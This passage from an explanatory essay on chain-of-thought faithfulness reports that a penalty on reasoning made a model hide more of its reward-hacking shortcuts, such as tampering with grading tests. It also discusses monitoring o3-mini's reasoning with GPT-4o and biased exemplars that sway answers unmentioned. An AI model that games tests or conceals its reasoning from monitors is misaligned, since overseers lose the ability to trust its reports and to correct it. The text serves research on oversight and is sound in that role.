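Training can also make a model's written reasoning less open. To estimate this effect, Google analysed an existing training run in which a penalty for reward hacking applied to the model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code. Google reported the measurements in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

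Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. At the start, the model took 11.2 percent of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, this share was 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones rose about fourfold:

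1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

A reader who relied on the chains would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the run was small and not part of any production model. The model still mentioned 63.6 percent of its shortcuts at the end, so the penalty made its chains much less reliable but not useless.

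### What each account would justify

If models only copied their prompts, a chain would be about as trustworthy as its exemplars, and only on problems of the same form. If the steps looked valid, that would be weak evidence that they suited the new problem. A user could predict the model's behaviour better from the exemplars than from the chain. The experiments with invalid rationales rule out strict copying of the reasoning, but the (A) exemplars show that a model can write new reasoning and still copy the answer.

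If exemplars work by helping the model identify the task, then a chain can be trusted as a sign of how the model interpreted the prompt. If the model responds to the stamp problem with a hint for a child, the user can see that it took the task to be tutoring and can expect more hints. But the steps may still be invalid, because the model can identify the task correctly and be bad at it.

The (A) exemplars also fit this account. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of four positions, each exemplar favours the task "argue for (A)" over "find the right answer" by 4 to 1. Ten exemplars favour it by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A model could adopt this task without any sign of it in the chain of thought, because a good argument for (A) looks much like a sincere attempt to answer the question.

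If the exemplars elicit inference, that would be the best reason to expect valid steps. A model that derives its steps by a general rule should also succeed with new names and numbers, apart from occasional slips, so a good solution to the stamp problem would help predict how it handles the next one. The chain might still omit some influences on the answer. For example, GPT-3.5 might have made sound inferences in both of its arguments about oil spills, while the bias determined which facts it used.

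If the model is recalling patterns from training, trust in its written reasoning should depend on how familiar the problem is. Most published solutions to school problems are sound, so recalled steps will often be right. But if the digits of Omar's total have to be swapped, the model may write the usual steps just as fluently and get the answer wrong. The chain would also look like a derivation even though the model had not derived the answer, much as GPT-4 reached right answers after wrong chains when decoding the common shift of 13.

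These accounts therefore support different degrees of trust in a model's steps and in predictions based on them, but none gives much reason to expect the steps to reveal what influenced the answer. The accounts explain where the steps come from, but a model could copy, recall or infer every step and still leave out what made it favour one answer. To find out how much the steps reveal, researchers have to change a possible influence on the answer and read the resulting chains, as Turpin and colleagues did.

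### Why chains are still worth reading

The best reason to read a model's written reasoning is that the model sometimes needs it to solve a problem. Puduppully and colleagues' networks could solve short problems without readable steps but needed them for long ones. When a model depends on its steps, they carry information about how it reached the answer, even if some are wrong.

This argument is weaker for hints and biased exemplars. Choosing (A) because (A) was the answer in every exemplar, or following a professor's opinion, takes very little computation, so the model can do either without writing about it. A chain is more likely to reveal a plan that takes many steps than a simple influence that affects the answer directly.

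*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, while o3-mini worked on programming tasks. This could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs. This shows that chains of thought can contain useful information about a model's behaviour even if they are incomplete.

Even when a chain omits something that influenced the answer, its written steps can still matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In the stamp problem, a user's suggestion might lead the model to consider 25 first, while the written subtraction still helps determine its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but still considers any notable amount of it dangerous.

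Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of a chain. A supervisor has good reason to investigate if a model writes that it plans to tamper with a test, but learns much less from a chain that contains nothing suspicious, since the model may have left something out. Chains are therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out, and Google's result suggests that penalising what models write can make chains less useful for both.

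### Checking steps from outside

Some steps can be checked without trusting the model. A calculator can confirm that 18 + 27 = 45, whether the model inferred the sum, recalled it or copied it from an exemplar. A proof checker such as Lean can likewise verify a mathematical proof without any information about how the system found it.

But a checker confirms only what someone gives it to check. The calculator would also show that 45 + 20 = 65, although Omar and his brother sold the 20 stamps. To trust the answer, we need to know that the operations fit the question and that the arithmetic is right. Likewise, a computer-checked proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to check that it is the statement they meant.

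Checking the steps also doesn't guarantee that the model used them to reach its answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the model translate a question into a program, which another system then runs. For the stamp problem, the program might add 18 and 27, subtract 20 and print the result. The answer must then come from the written steps. Young notes that this doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. The guarantee also doesn't cover why the model wrote that program.

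A second language model is a much less reliable checker. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* had models look for clearly illogical steps in their own solutions, in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a flag from this checker is weak evidence of an error.

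Even a perfect check of every written step would not reveal why the model chose its answer. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice version of the stamp problem is (A), and the answers to the preceding exemplars were also (A). The model chooses (A) because of that pattern and writes 18 + 27 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25. Both equations are correct, and so is the answer. To discover the effect of the exemplars, someone would have to move 25 to another position and see whether the model still chose 25.
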